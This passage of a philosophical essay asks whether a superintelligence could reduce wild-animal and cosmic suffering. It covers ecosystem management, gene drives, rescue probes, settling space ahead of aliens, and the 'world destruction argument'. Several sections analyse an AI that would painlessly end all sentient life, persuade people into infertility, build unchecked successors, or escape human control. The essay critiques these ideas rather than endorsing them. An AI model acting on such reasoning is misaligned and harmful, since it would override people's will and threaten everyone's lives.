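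Browning and Veit also rework an example from the philosopher Oscar Horta, about a pair of Atlantic cod with two million eggs. They suppose that a tenth of the eggs hatch, and that each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers for ten seconds before it dies. Adjusted for sentience, that adds up to 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, of suffering, which they score at the maximum intensity of 100. The two survivors live 16 years each in a barely pleasant state, scored at 0.1. Browning and Veit say that pleasure outweighs suffering by more than eight to one, though their figures give about five to one.

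The result changes easily with the assumed numbers. If each hatchling suffers for a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering outweighs well-being. If the adults' lives rate 1 instead of 0.1, each hatchling would have to suffer for more than eight minutes for that to happen. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and Browning and Veit say that only measurement can settle the question.

People who give priority to preventing suffering may refuse to weigh happiness against it at all, because the mild contentment of two old cod does nothing for the hatchlings. Browning and Veit quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad: "my orgasms cannot be traded off against others' agony". Both sides accept that nature contains a great deal of suffering, which is enough to make reducing it worthwhile. Whether suffering outweighs happiness matters more to anyone who proposes having fewer wild animals, or none.

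### Managing an ecosystem

Curing a disease or removing a predator would not reduce the number of early deaths for long. In a stable population of fish that lay 10,000 eggs, 9,998 of each brood must die early, and most of those that escape predators will starve. Such help can make their deaths gentler, but early deaths will become rarer only if fewer animals are born.

Ng illustrates this with a species whose members have a lifetime welfare of 2 if they grow up and −1 if they die young. If an adult has ten offspring and three survive, their total welfare is 2 × 3 − 7 = −1. If it has five offspring and two survive, the total is 2 × 2 − 3 = +1. He also reports that in a standard model of competing species, birth rates don't affect eventual population sizes, so fewer births need not mean fewer adults.

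In a real sea, a cod that laid only ten eggs would leave no descendants unless something protected its young, and the animals that eat cod larvae would lose a source of food. Ecologists have good reason to distrust a plan that changes one species without accounting for the effects on others. Cameron Meyer Shorb, of the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, says the difficulty is knowing whether an intervention does more good than harm when its indirect effects on other species are included. He mentions continuing to push back the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living mammals. That would spare many deer a horrible death, but the extra deer would eat plants that other animals need.

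Ng accepted this objection for his own time. He opposed drastic action in the near future and asked only for research, though he expected science would one day make it safe to lower animals' birth rates.

A superintelligence is the obvious candidate for achieving this. It could track far more species than any team of ecologists, test changes on isolated islands, and lower the fertility of predators and prey together to keep their populations in balance. It might still be unable to forecast an ecosystem decades ahead, because small measurement errors can grow into large ones. But it wouldn't need a perfect forecast if it monitored the ecosystem continuously and adjusted its interventions. The ecological objection would then apply mainly to irreversible changes, such as extinctions. As with simulated wars, though, a detailed enough model of an ecosystem might itself contain animals that suffer.

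A superintelligence could start by helping wild animals in ways that may not require judging whether nature is good or bad. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that reducing a population from the most its habitat can support to a less crowded level could improve welfare, even when nobody knows if the animals' lives are worth living.

### Gradients of bliss

Pearce wants to go further and change what animals feel. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he proposed using genetic engineering to replace pain with "gradients of bliss". An animal would still feel better in some conditions than in others, and would still act on the difference, but even its worst moments would be pleasant. Suppose being hungry feels like −4 to a deer and being fed feels like +4. If an engineer raised both by 6, being hungry would feel like +2 and being fed like +10. The gap of 8 that sends the deer looking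 for food would stay the same.

Ng raised the same possibility in 1995, when he asked why starving animals suffer instead of merely enjoying themselves less. His answer was that suffering saves energy. If each extra unit of feeling takes more energy than the last, a modest reward plus a modest punishment usually takes less than a reward twice as large. If he is right, a designer with energy to spare could do without pain.

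Pearce's idea has some mathematical support from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves a program's best strategy unchanged, provided that its task never ends. But animals die, so if every moment of life were pleasant, staying alive would be worth more, and a mother that would once have risked her life for her young might stop doing so. Feeling may also depend on contrast, so that an animal accustomed to +10 would experience +2 as misery. Nobody yet knows whether a brain could keep the whole range of feeling pleasant for a lifetime.

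Human cases offer a little evidence. In 2019, Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation who felt almost no pain and very little anxiety (*British Journal of Anaesthesia*). She had lived an ordinary life into her seventies, although she often cut or burned herself without noticing. Her case shows that a person can manage with far less suffering than usual. It doesn't test Pearce's proposal, because she had no pleasant substitute for the warning that pain gives, and a wild mouse that failed to notice a burn would get no medical care.

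Pearce's 2016 essay *Compassionate Biology* proposes spreading such changes through wild populations with gene drives. A gene drive is an engineered stretch of DNA that a parent passes to nearly all of its offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread even if it makes its carriers slightly less fit. But if animals that still felt ordinary pain left more descendants, any mutation that restored pain would spread too. Whoever ran the programme would have to keep counteracting such mutations for as long as the animals bred, which is a strong reason to think that only a lasting and very capable institution could attempt it.

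Others object that such a programme would take away animals' freedom. The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that people should treat communities of wild animals rather like sovereign nations, which outsiders may sometimes assist but may not govern. An AI that set the birth rate and temperament of every deer would be governing them. Defenders of the programme can reply that self-government has little value for a fish that dies an hour after hatching. That reply is convincing for larvae but less so for wolves or elephants, which pursue aims of their own and may want young that a contraceptive would deny them. The objection applies less to Pearce's method than to birth control, because his method would alter animals before they existed and leave them to make their own choices afterwards.

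### Would an aligned AI want to?

The answer depends on whose values the AI has. If it follows the values most people hold today, it will have to weigh their dislike of seeing animals in pain against their love of wilderness, which they value in part because nobody runs it. They would no longer consider a forest wild if a machine decided how many fawns were born there, even if it looked healthy.

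Defenders of intervention reply that people admire untamed nature from a safe distance while the animals in it suffer. Ng asked, "What if we were one of the suffering species?" Nobody thinks that smallpox deserved protection because it was natural. This is a good reply to a philosopher who believes that wildness justifies suffering, but it would not change the behavior of an AI built to give people what they want. Such an AI might preserve nature reserves, and the suffering in them, for as long as it existed.

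An AI built to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer could reach a different answer. People who knew what a starving fawn feels might care less about leaving it alone, or they might decide that wild nature is worth the suffering. The AI could also compromise by keeping every species and landscape and dulling only the pain of newly hatched fish and insects, which visitors would not notice. Some people would still object, but they would not have lost any species or landscape they loved.

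### How AI models treat animals now

Present AI models are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would value, but researchers can at least test them. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models act as booking agents. In each of 13 scenarios, a customer asked for an exciting experience without mentioning animal welfare, and the model searched a catalogue of six to eight options and bought one. The option that best matched the request always involved exploiting animals. For a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for example, the model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options and recorded 156 choices for each model.

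Picking at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 64.7 per cent. The other nine models scored significantly below chance, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19 per cent. When the researchers told the models that they worked for an ethical travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the scores rose by 17 to 77 points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94 per cent.

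The comparison with chance may make the models look worse than they are, because an agent that gives customers what they ask for will book the bullfight. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* acknowledges this, and the researchers have not yet tested human travel agents on the same task. The effect of the company's description is more informative. These models seem able to take animals into account but tend to do so when the people deploying them care, which is roughly what one would expect of an AI aligned with its operator. If a superintelligence behaved this way, the fate of wild animals would depend on whether whoever was in charge cared about them.

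The models' answers to direct questions are also mixed. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave language models a psychological questionnaire on attitudes to animals, and most scored as slightly less prejudiced than the average person. Yet when the models had to choose between saving one human and saving many dogs or pigs, they favoured the human more strongly than people did.

AI developers and regulators have begun to mention animals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the many things a model should weigh. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks to non-human welfare as a systemic risk. A model could satisfy both documents by avoiding harm to animals in its own work, without trying to relieve the suffering of animals in the wild.

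Models mostly show concern for animals that account for few of the early deaths in the wild. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes a study in which models gave more protective answers about elephants and dolphins than about rodents, shrimps and sardines. The travel test used only mammals and birds. Most animals that die young are fish, insects and other small creatures with enormous broods, and an AI that had learned from people which animals to care about would probably give these the lowest priority.

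## Could it prevent suffering caused by nature or civilizations beyond Earth?

A superintelligence that could manage ecosystems on Earth might do the same on other planets, if animals live there. Writers have also suggested that it could settle nearby space before a crueller civilization did, deter a hostile civilization from attacking, or persuade aliens to treat their victims better, perhaps by offering them something in return. Managing ecosystems on other planets would help only if many animals suffer there and nobody there can help them. Settling space first would help only if aliens would otherwise come and would behave worse than whatever came from Earth. Deterrence and trade would work only with a civilization close enough to threaten or bargain with.

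### Cosmic rescue missions

Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of Pearce's replies to critics, proposes using von Neumann probes, which engineers have usually imagined as explorers. These robots would build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars. Pearce thinks they would take millions or tens of millions of years to cover the Milky Way and may never get beyond our supercluster of galaxies.

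Pearce also gives a reason to expect that alien animals would suffer much as ours do. Early life probably has to be carbon-based and need liquid water, so it would arise in a fairly narrow range of habitats. Pleasure and pain are an efficient way to steer the behaviour of creatures that move about in such habitats, so natural selection may have produced them many times. Nobody has detected an advanced civilization that might help these animals, so Pearce tentatively concludes that helping them is "up to us."

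This requires animals to be fairly common and technological species to be very rare, which is possible. Earth has had animals for more than 500 million years and radio for little more than a century, so a visitor at a random moment in that time would almost certainly have found animals but no technological species.

In a 2025 talk, *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce called human spacefaring unrealistic and said that only AI could carry out the rescues. But he thinks digital computers can never be conscious, because they cannot bind separate pieces of information into a single experience. In his view, the rescuers would be "digital zombies", and he asked, but did not answer, how they could tell which creatures feel anything. This problem remains even if computers can be conscious. Scientists judge whether a fish feels pain partly by comparing its nerves with ours and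 by testing whether painkillers change its behaviour. An alien animal would share no ancestors with us, and our painkillers might not affect it.

A probe that found suffering animals could let them die out or alter their genes so that they no longer suffered. Pearce calls these options retirement and reprogramming, and considers retirement politically unacceptable. Reprogramming would require maintaining the genetic changes on every inhabited planet for as long as animals bred there.

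Tomasik likes the idea of rescue missions but doubts they would do much good. As of the 2019 update to Tomasik's essay on future suffering, nobody had found life beyond Earth, and any that exists may mostly resemble bacteria or plants. People might not support a rescue either. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would not want to use the energy unless they planned to mine the planets anyway.

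Tomasik would expect settling space to increase suffering even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and our descendants were determined to help them. Life on a planet uses very little of its star's energy. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A civilization that captured all of it could run a vast number of computations, some of which might suffer. If those computations contained one-millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth, their total suffering would still be about 2,000 times Earth's.

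This objection applies to a civilization that rescues animals while expanding for other reasons. A superintelligence that cared only about the rescue could use as little energy as possible and avoid running anything that might suffer. But very few people would want to devote so many resources to alien animals and none to themselves.

### Spreading wildlife instead

Humanity may be more likely to spread wild-animal suffering beyond Earth than to end it. Settlers might terraform planets, changing the air and climate until life from Earth can survive there. Enthusiasts might practise directed panspermia, sending capsules of microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that more complex life will evolve.

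Tomasik gives several reasons why spreading wildlife would be easier than rescuing it. More planets can probably support life than already have it, and we know that some animals from Earth are sentient. A capsule of microbes is also far simpler than a probe that can redesign an ecosystem. Terraforming would take thousands of years and may not matter much, because digital minds should arrive long before it finished and don't need air or soil. But those minds could run simulations of nature, using material from almost any planet to build the computers.

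Some people consider it a duty to seed other planets with microbes. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* attributes this view to biocentrists, who value life for its own sake and so prefer a living universe to a lifeless one. Welfarists, who care how creatures feel, worry that these microbes would eventually evolve into animals that suffer. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, finds that seeding might be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on what one values. The people who launched the microbes would almost certainly never see what grew from them. *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* therefore argues that the case for launching them has to rest on something other than human well-being.

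A singleton could prevent some of this suffering without leaving Earth, by enforcing a ban on seeding other planets with life. One determined group could seed many planets, so the ban would have to stop every such group for as long as anyone had rockets. Such a ban could help whether or not aliens exist.

The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt would extend the restriction to settlement itself. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) argues that people should not take a step that is effectively irreversible, carries a real chance of catastrophe that nobody can yet reliably prevent, and could be delayed without losing comparable benefits. Peppiatt applies this to panspermia, self-sufficient colonies and creating vast populations of animals or digital minds, and also disputes the claim that settling space would reliably relieve alien suffering. A fleet of self-copying rescue probes would be about as hard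 to recall as microbes released into space, so the same argument seems to count against Pearce's missions for now. The condition about delay is the most open to challenge, because someone else might settle the space first.

### Arriving before someone worse

Tomasik calculated how likely aliens would have to be to settle a region of space for us to reduce suffering by settling it first. He scored a region that nobody settles at 0, one settled by people with humane values at −0.5 and one settled by a typical alien civilization at −1. The scores measure only suffering. P is the probability that aliens settle the region if we don't.

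If humane values are certain to stay in control, settling gets a score of −0.5 and staying home gets an average score of −P, so settling is better when P is greater than 0.5.

But humane values might lose control. Competition could replace them, or an uncontrolled AI could take over. Let Q be the probability of this, and suppose the result is as bad as alien settlement. Settling then scores

−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) = −0.5 − 0.5Q,

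so P must be greater than 0.5 + 0.5Q. If Q is 0.5, P must exceed 0.75. Tomasik thinks 0.5 may well be too low for Q, given how often one ruling power has replaced another on Earth. If Q is 0.8, P must exceed 0.9.

An uncontrolled AI might cause much more suffering than a typical alien civilization, or much less. Let H be its score, which is zero or negative, and assume that aliens are as likely as we are to lose control. Settling from Earth now scores HQ − 0.5(1 − Q), and leaving the region to possible aliens scores P × [HQ − (1 − Q)]. With Q at 0.5, settling is better when

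0.5H − 0.25 > P × (0.5H − 0.5).

Doubling both sides gives H − 0.5 > P × (H − 1). Since H − 1 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

| Score of an uncontrolled AI (H) | Settling from Earth | Certain alien settlement | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −3 | −1.75 | −2 | 0.875 |
| −9 | −4.75 | −5 | 0.95 |

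In every row, settling from Earth scores 0.25 better than guaranteed alien settlement. That advantage comes entirely from humans being kinder than aliens when each keeps control. As an uncontrolled AI gets worse, the same 0.25 becomes a smaller part of the total, so P must be higher to justify the risk.

All of this assumes that people would cause half as much suffering as aliens. If people would cause just as much, settling first would increase expected suffering unless the aliens were certain to come (P = 1), in which case it would make no difference.

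Tomasik suspects that humans are kinder than average, since we seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth. But parental care and trade probably helped make us empathetic, and any species that built spacecraft may have needed them too. We also tend to approve of our own morals because we grew up with them. The minds our descendants ran on computers might also resemble ours more closely than those run by aliens would, so more of them might suffer in ways we recognise.

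An aligned superintelligence whose makers cared deeply about suffering might score far better than −0.5. If it scored −0.05 and Q were 0, settling first would reduce suffering as long as P exceeded 0.05. But if Q is 0.5 and an uncontrolled AI scores −1, P must exceed 0.525, which means the aliens must be more likely than not to come. Greater concern for suffering therefore achieves little until people can be confident of keeping control of the AI.

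Even a P too low to justify settling makes settlement look less harmful. With humane settlement at −0.5, alien settlement at −1 and P at 0.4, settling adds 0.1 units of suffering instead of 0.5. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz use this point to argue that pessimists about humanity's future should be more concerned about human extinction. If we died out, aliens or an uncontrolled AI we had built might settle space. Another animal species could also develop a technological civilization during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable.

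Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most people to prefer settlement by humans to any of these. They reason that the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human brains and culture, and so would overlap more with our descendants' values than with anyone else's. This is plausible for values in general but less convincing for suffering, because an alien civilization could share almost none of our values and still create very few minds that suffer.

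### How likely are the aliens?

Hanson and three colleagues gave one of the best-known estimates in 2021, with their model of "grabby" aliens, meaning civilizations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. If intelligent life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear far in the future, around small stars that burn for trillions of years, so humanity seems strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby aliens are filling the universe, so a species that had not appeared by about now never would.

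They estimated that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If so, P is high for much of the space that our descendants could reach. But the estimate assumes that our early arrival needs explaining. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead started from scientists' uncertainty about the origin of life and intelligence. They put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 39 to 85 per cent. Civilizations could still arise later, but for most of that range, P might be below 0.5.

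A series of forum posts on the "existence neutrality hypothesis" goes further than the grabby aliens model. The hypothesis is that little would be lost if humanity never settled space, because other civilizations would take most of the same resources and use them similarly. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess that they would take 84 per cent, and a conservative estimate of 64 per cent.

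Both figures depend on some form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose. Someone who reasons this way is in effect deciding for every exact copy of humanity in a very large universe. Regions where civilizations are common should contain more of those copies, so they count for more in the decision. People who reject this theory have much less reason to accept the 84 per cent figure.

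If we use these shares as P in Tomasik's first formula, a P of 0.84 favours settling only if Q is below 0.68, and a P of 0.64 only if Q is below 0.28. But the hypothesis also includes the claim that aliens would use the resources much as we would. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that we know too little about the far future to assume our civilization would do unusually well or badly, and that we should expect similar value from others unless we find that humanity is very abnormal. If human-led settlement caused 95 per cent as much suffering as alien settlement, P would have to exceed 0.95 even with Q at 0. So someone who accepts the whole hypothesis has little reason to settle first to reduce suffering.

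Expansion is also less urgent than the idea of a race suggests. If two civilizations expand towards each other at half the speed of light and meet after a billion years, starting a thousand years late moves the border between them by only 250 light-years, out of about 500 million that each has travelled. A civilization that spent those thousand years on alignment would lose almost no territory. If that work reduced Q from 0.5 to 0.1, the required P would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. This supports Peppiatt's view that settlement can wait, even for people who believe that cruel aliens are on their way.

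### Can civilizations deter one another?

Torres, a writer on existential risk, thinks that settling space would produce hostile civilizations even if no aliens exist. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) gives a shorter version of the argument Torres had made in the journal *Futures*. People on different planets would evolve separately and modify their bodies and brains in different ways. Over time they would struggle to understand one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each civilization would arm itself out of caution, its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat, and war could follow even if everyone wanted peace.

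On Earth, governments limit this kind of fear by punishing whoever attacks first. Torres argues that no government could do so across space. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80, so police would arrive too late to help. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) draws on a study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to suggest that a government could control space only within about six light-months of its centre. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away.

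Torres thinks deterrence, which does not need a government, would also fail. A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can tell who attacked and survives with enough strength to strike back. Identifying the attacker would be difficult among perhaps billions of civilizations. Torres also expects weapons to improve faster than defences, as they often have, and a civilization could be destroyed during even a short period of vulnerability.

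Fear of attack makes this worse. Suppose a civilization would gain 10 units by destroying a neighbour and lose 100 if the neighbour's allies identified it and struck back. It holds off if the chance of being identified is above 10 per cent. Now suppose it also sees a 20 per cent chance that the neighbour will otherwise attack and inflict a loss of 100. Striking first would also avoid that expected loss of 20, so the chance of being identified must be above 30 per cent to deter it.

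Astronomer Milan Ćirković's 2019 reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that war between stars would hardly ever be worth fighting. An invading fleet would have to carry its supplies across light-years, while the defenders could draw on a whole planetary system and destroy the system's resources before losing them. Anyone who wanted material could take it from billions of undefended stars. A movement that wanted converts could send messages, which would take far fewer resources than sending soldiers. Ćirković also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the Milky Way's stars would need at least the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and would take tens of millions of years to work.

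The reply deals well with plunder and conquest but less well with attacks made out of fear. A frightened civilization could attack without wanting its neighbour's resources or sending a fleet. It could launch a heavy object at 99 per cent of the speed of light from ten light-years away, and the victims would see the launch only about five weeks before the impact. But a civilization spread across many stars would be very hard to destroy in one attack, and the survivors could retaliate. Expansion might therefore make deterrence more credible after a dangerous early period.

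The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), doubts that isolated colonies would fear each other much, because they would not compete for the same resources and might hardly care what people 200 light-years away were doing. He also points out that Torres's argument, as he reads it, shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Even so, the possibility of such a war is a reason for caution.

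Ćirković makes an exception for a large gap in technology, which is unlikely between branches of humanity but possible between us and aliens. If Torres is right about the weapons, a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target for any aliens who expanded. Torres avoids this problem by assuming there are none. Anyone who worries about hostile aliens cannot make that assumption, and would need a superintelligence, on Earth or in space, strong enough to deter an attack.

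A superintelligence might also be able to govern distant colonies, at least those of our own descendants. Empires had to send orders to governors who could rebel, but a superintelligence could send every colony a copy of itself with the same goals. The copies would agree on how to treat an offender without waiting decades for instructions. This would work only as long as their goals stayed the same. Tomasik reports researcher Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that pressure from alien competitors might push even a singleton to build stronger successors quickly, before it could check that they shared its goals.

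Deterring an alien attack would protect its intended targets but would not help anyone the aliens mistreated at home. To stop that, a superintelligence would have to threaten war unless the cruelty ended. It would have to detect the cruelty from light-years away, and if its threat failed, it would have to fight or lose credibility.

Threats could also add suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list "strategic reasons", alongside altruism and sadism, as a motive for creating minds in extreme bliss or agony. A civilization known to care about suffering anywhere would invite the kind of extortion that competing AIs might practise, and distance would make the bargaining more dangerous. If the two sides were 1,000 light-years apart, the one making a threat would wait 2,000 years for an answer. It might set up a system to carry out the threat automatically, and that system could act before an offer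 to compromise arrived. Simulating a war in detail to plan for it could add suffering too, even if nobody fought the war.

### Persuading or paying them

Persuasion would be much less dangerous than war, and an advanced alien civilization might be willing to listen. Tomasik imagines aliens who run simulations of nature for science or amusement, and suggests we might convince them to be more humane. Some improvements could require no sacrifice from the aliens, who might not have realised that their simulated animals suffer, or might not know how to get the same results without the suffering.

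Trade could achieve more if the aliens don't care about suffering. A civilization that already controls a galaxy probably gains little from one more star, so it might give up a minor project for little in return. Suppose that it would lose 1 unit of value by making its simulations painless, and that a superintelligence from Earth values the change at 100. The superintelligence could offer 2 units' worth of scientific knowledge, sent by radio, and both sides would gain. But aliens who learned that they could get knowledge by ending cruel simulations might start new ones to trade away. The superintelligence would also need a way to check that the aliens had kept their promise.

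The aliens might refuse to listen. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* considers an alien invasion a minuscule risk but ranks a "SETI-attack", in which a signal from space does the damage, among the largest risks aliens pose to us. Aliens who reasoned the same way would be wary of a message from an unknown superintelligence, especially a very persuasive one.

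In principle, civilizations too far apart ever to communicate might still cooperate. In what philosophers call acausal trade, each side works out what a distant agent would want and provides some of it, expecting the other to reason the same way and do the same. Neither side could ever find out whether the other had done its part. A superintelligence that cared about suffering might carry out some harmless project that distant aliens would value, in the hope that they were preventing suffering in their own region. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention this as one way our descendants might improve a universe already full of suffering, but they consider the whole topic highly speculative.

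## Would a superintelligence set on ending suffering end life?

A probe that found a planet of suffering animals could stop the suffering by letting the animals die out, and a superintelligence on Earth could do the same to us. If only suffering counts, no world is better than one without sentient beings, and a world of very happy people is worse if even one of them will ever have a headache. An AI that cared only about minimizing suffering would therefore prefer painlessly ending all sentient life to any future that contained the slightest pain. Philosophers call this the world destruction argument, and they used it against strict negative utilitarianism decades before anyone applied it to AI.

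### A ruler with a painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should demand "the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness". R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied by imagining a ruler whose weapon could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would be certain to reduce suffering. On Popper's principle, the ruler would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart called such an act wicked. He added that the principle would even favour some painful killings, since a lifetime of toothache and illness is usually worse than the brief pain of a stabbing.

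Popper also held two other principles, roughly that we should tolerate the tolerant and that there should be no tyranny. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after a "benevolent world-exploder" had killed everyone. If Popper insisted that his other principles held regardless of their effect on suffering, Smart thought that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would override them. The first reply works well against someone who cares only about suffering. The second assumes that preventing suffering must always take priority over other principles, which Popper didn't need to accept.

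Killing everyone on Earth might not minimize suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) points out that if only humans died, more wild animals could live and suffer in the space humans left. If all sentient life died, it might evolve again, or aliens might settle regions that our descendants would have treated better. Smart's ruler has good reason to hesitate, because the ruler can act only once. A superintelligence would have much less reason, since it could stay behind to stop life from evolving again and send probes to do the same elsewhere.

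### A superintelligence that means well

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached a similar conclusion without giving the AI a negative utilitarian goal. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he imagines a superintelligence that people recognise as a better moral reasoner than themselves. It respects their wish to maximise happiness, but it discovers that biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience, and that they deceive themselves about this. It also notices that people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that they value minimising suffering above all, without having realised it. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

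Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, but they generally oppose killing those who already exist. Metzinger never describes what his superintelligence does after it "decides to act benevolently", but he predicts that humans would immediately declare war on it. He thinks most people could never accept its conclusion, however good the arguments, because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to go on living.

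Metzinger stipulates that the AI is not misaligned. It understands its makers' values, tries to make them consistent, and starts from an intuition that many of them share. He doesn't suppose that it has discovered a moral truth, since he thinks there are none. Some philosophers already accept much of its reasoning. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which promotes suffering-focused ethics, repeats Knutsson's list of academics with such sympathies, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian".

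Metzinger says that the scenario is not a prediction and that its claim about how bad most lives are may be false. It is also doubtful that the urgency of suffering supports that claim, since someone can believe that those who are suffering should get help first and that most lives are worth living. Appealing to existence bias, our evolved wish to live, doesn't show that most lives are bad either, because evolution also gave us pain and our sense that pain is urgent. An AI that distrusted our wish to live because it evolved would need some reason to trust our judgements about suffering.

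Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that the makers could leave the ethics to the AI, because they would have to tell it how to work out what people value. If it relied on people's choices, it would see them choosing to live and could never call that a bias. If it relied on what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it would need to pick one of many ways to resolve their inconsistencies. Gloor also thinks that an AI that looks only at good and bad experiences misses people's life goals. The makers would therefore still face the alignment problem that Metzinger set aside, because they would have to choose a method, and their choice may decide whether the AI recommends extinction.

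### Classical utilitarians have the same problem

Smart thought that classical utilitarianism escaped his objection because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson replies that killing everyone can also be right under classical utilitarianism, as long as happier beings take their place. The table uses invented figures for everything that happens after the choice and assumes the killing is painless.

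| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone lives on** | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| **Everyone dies and happier beings replace them** | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| **Everyone dies and nobody replaces them** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian should choose the second outcome and a negative utilitarian the third, so both would kill everyone. If the third were unavailable, the classical utilitarian would still kill everyone, but the negative utilitarian would not, because replacement triples the suffering. Knutsson finds killing to create more happiness more objectionable than killing to reduce suffering. We sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, but hardly anyone thinks we may kill a person to make room for a happier one.

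Knutsson also argues that no experience is better than neutral. When he examines his own moments of great success, he finds mainly relief. If he is right, any tally of happiness and suffering should count happiness as zero. Most people would say they have felt real joy. Knutsson suspects the disagreement is partly about how to label experiences, so there is no obvious way to resolve it.

Some utilitarians reply that a good person would follow firm rules against killing, because people who calculate in each case tend to go wrong. Knutsson answers that this doesn't make the killing wrong in theory, and that with so much at stake it might be best for at least one powerful person to be prepared to kill. The utilitarians' reply is even less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would have less need for simple rules if it could calculate well.

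The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a prominent critic of negative utilitarianism, has accepted part of Knutsson's case. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, he wrote in 2022 that many common objections to the theory have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so have "little force" in comparing the two. But this helps only in choosing between those theories. A designer should not make either one a superintelligence's goal if both could lead it to kill everyone.

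### Rights, consent and cooperation

A person can give priority to preventing suffering and still believe that other things matter. According to Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, some philosophers add human rights as a side constraint, meaning a limit on what anyone may do even for a good result. An AI under such a constraint may not kill someone, however much suffering the killing would prevent. If the AI instead counted a killing as a harm equal to 1,000 units of suffering, it would kill someone to prevent 1,001.

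A rule against killing would still allow the superintelligence to make everyone infertile. A right to decide whether to have children would forbid that, but the AI could then try persuasion. If it gave people honest arguments and they freely stopped having children, it would have violated nobody's rights. But it might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and then their agreement would mean little. A workable rule about consent would therefore have to restrict how the AI influences people as well as what it does to them.

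A superintelligence set on ending suffering may also have practical reasons not to end life. Knutsson argues that negative and classical utilitarians both have strong reasons to compromise with people who hold other values, since they will need cooperation to achieve their most important aims. He also mentions a version of the reasoning behind acausal trade. An agent that kills everyone gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing things it would hate, so restraint may serve even its own goal better.

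The first reason is convincing for people and for AIs with rivals, but not for a singleton, which would need nobody's cooperation. The second would apply to a singleton only if it accepted a disputed theory of how to make decisions. Cooperation matters more for the people who choose the AI's goal, while they can still stop one another. Gloor proposes that they aim for a future with the broadest possible support, comparatively little suffering, and safeguards against catastrophic failure. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out ending all births.

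He prefers what Metzinger calls "Scenario 2", in which the superintelligence changes our minds so that our lives go well, much as Pearce would redesign animals. But an AI whose only goal was to minimize suffering would have no reason to prefer this. At best, the redesigned minds would never suffer, and an empty world would contain no suffering either. If the redesign had even a one-in-a-million chance of failing and leaving somebody in pain, the AI would choose the empty world. It would accept that small risk only if it also placed some value on the minds' continued existence.

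### Would extinction be bad in itself?

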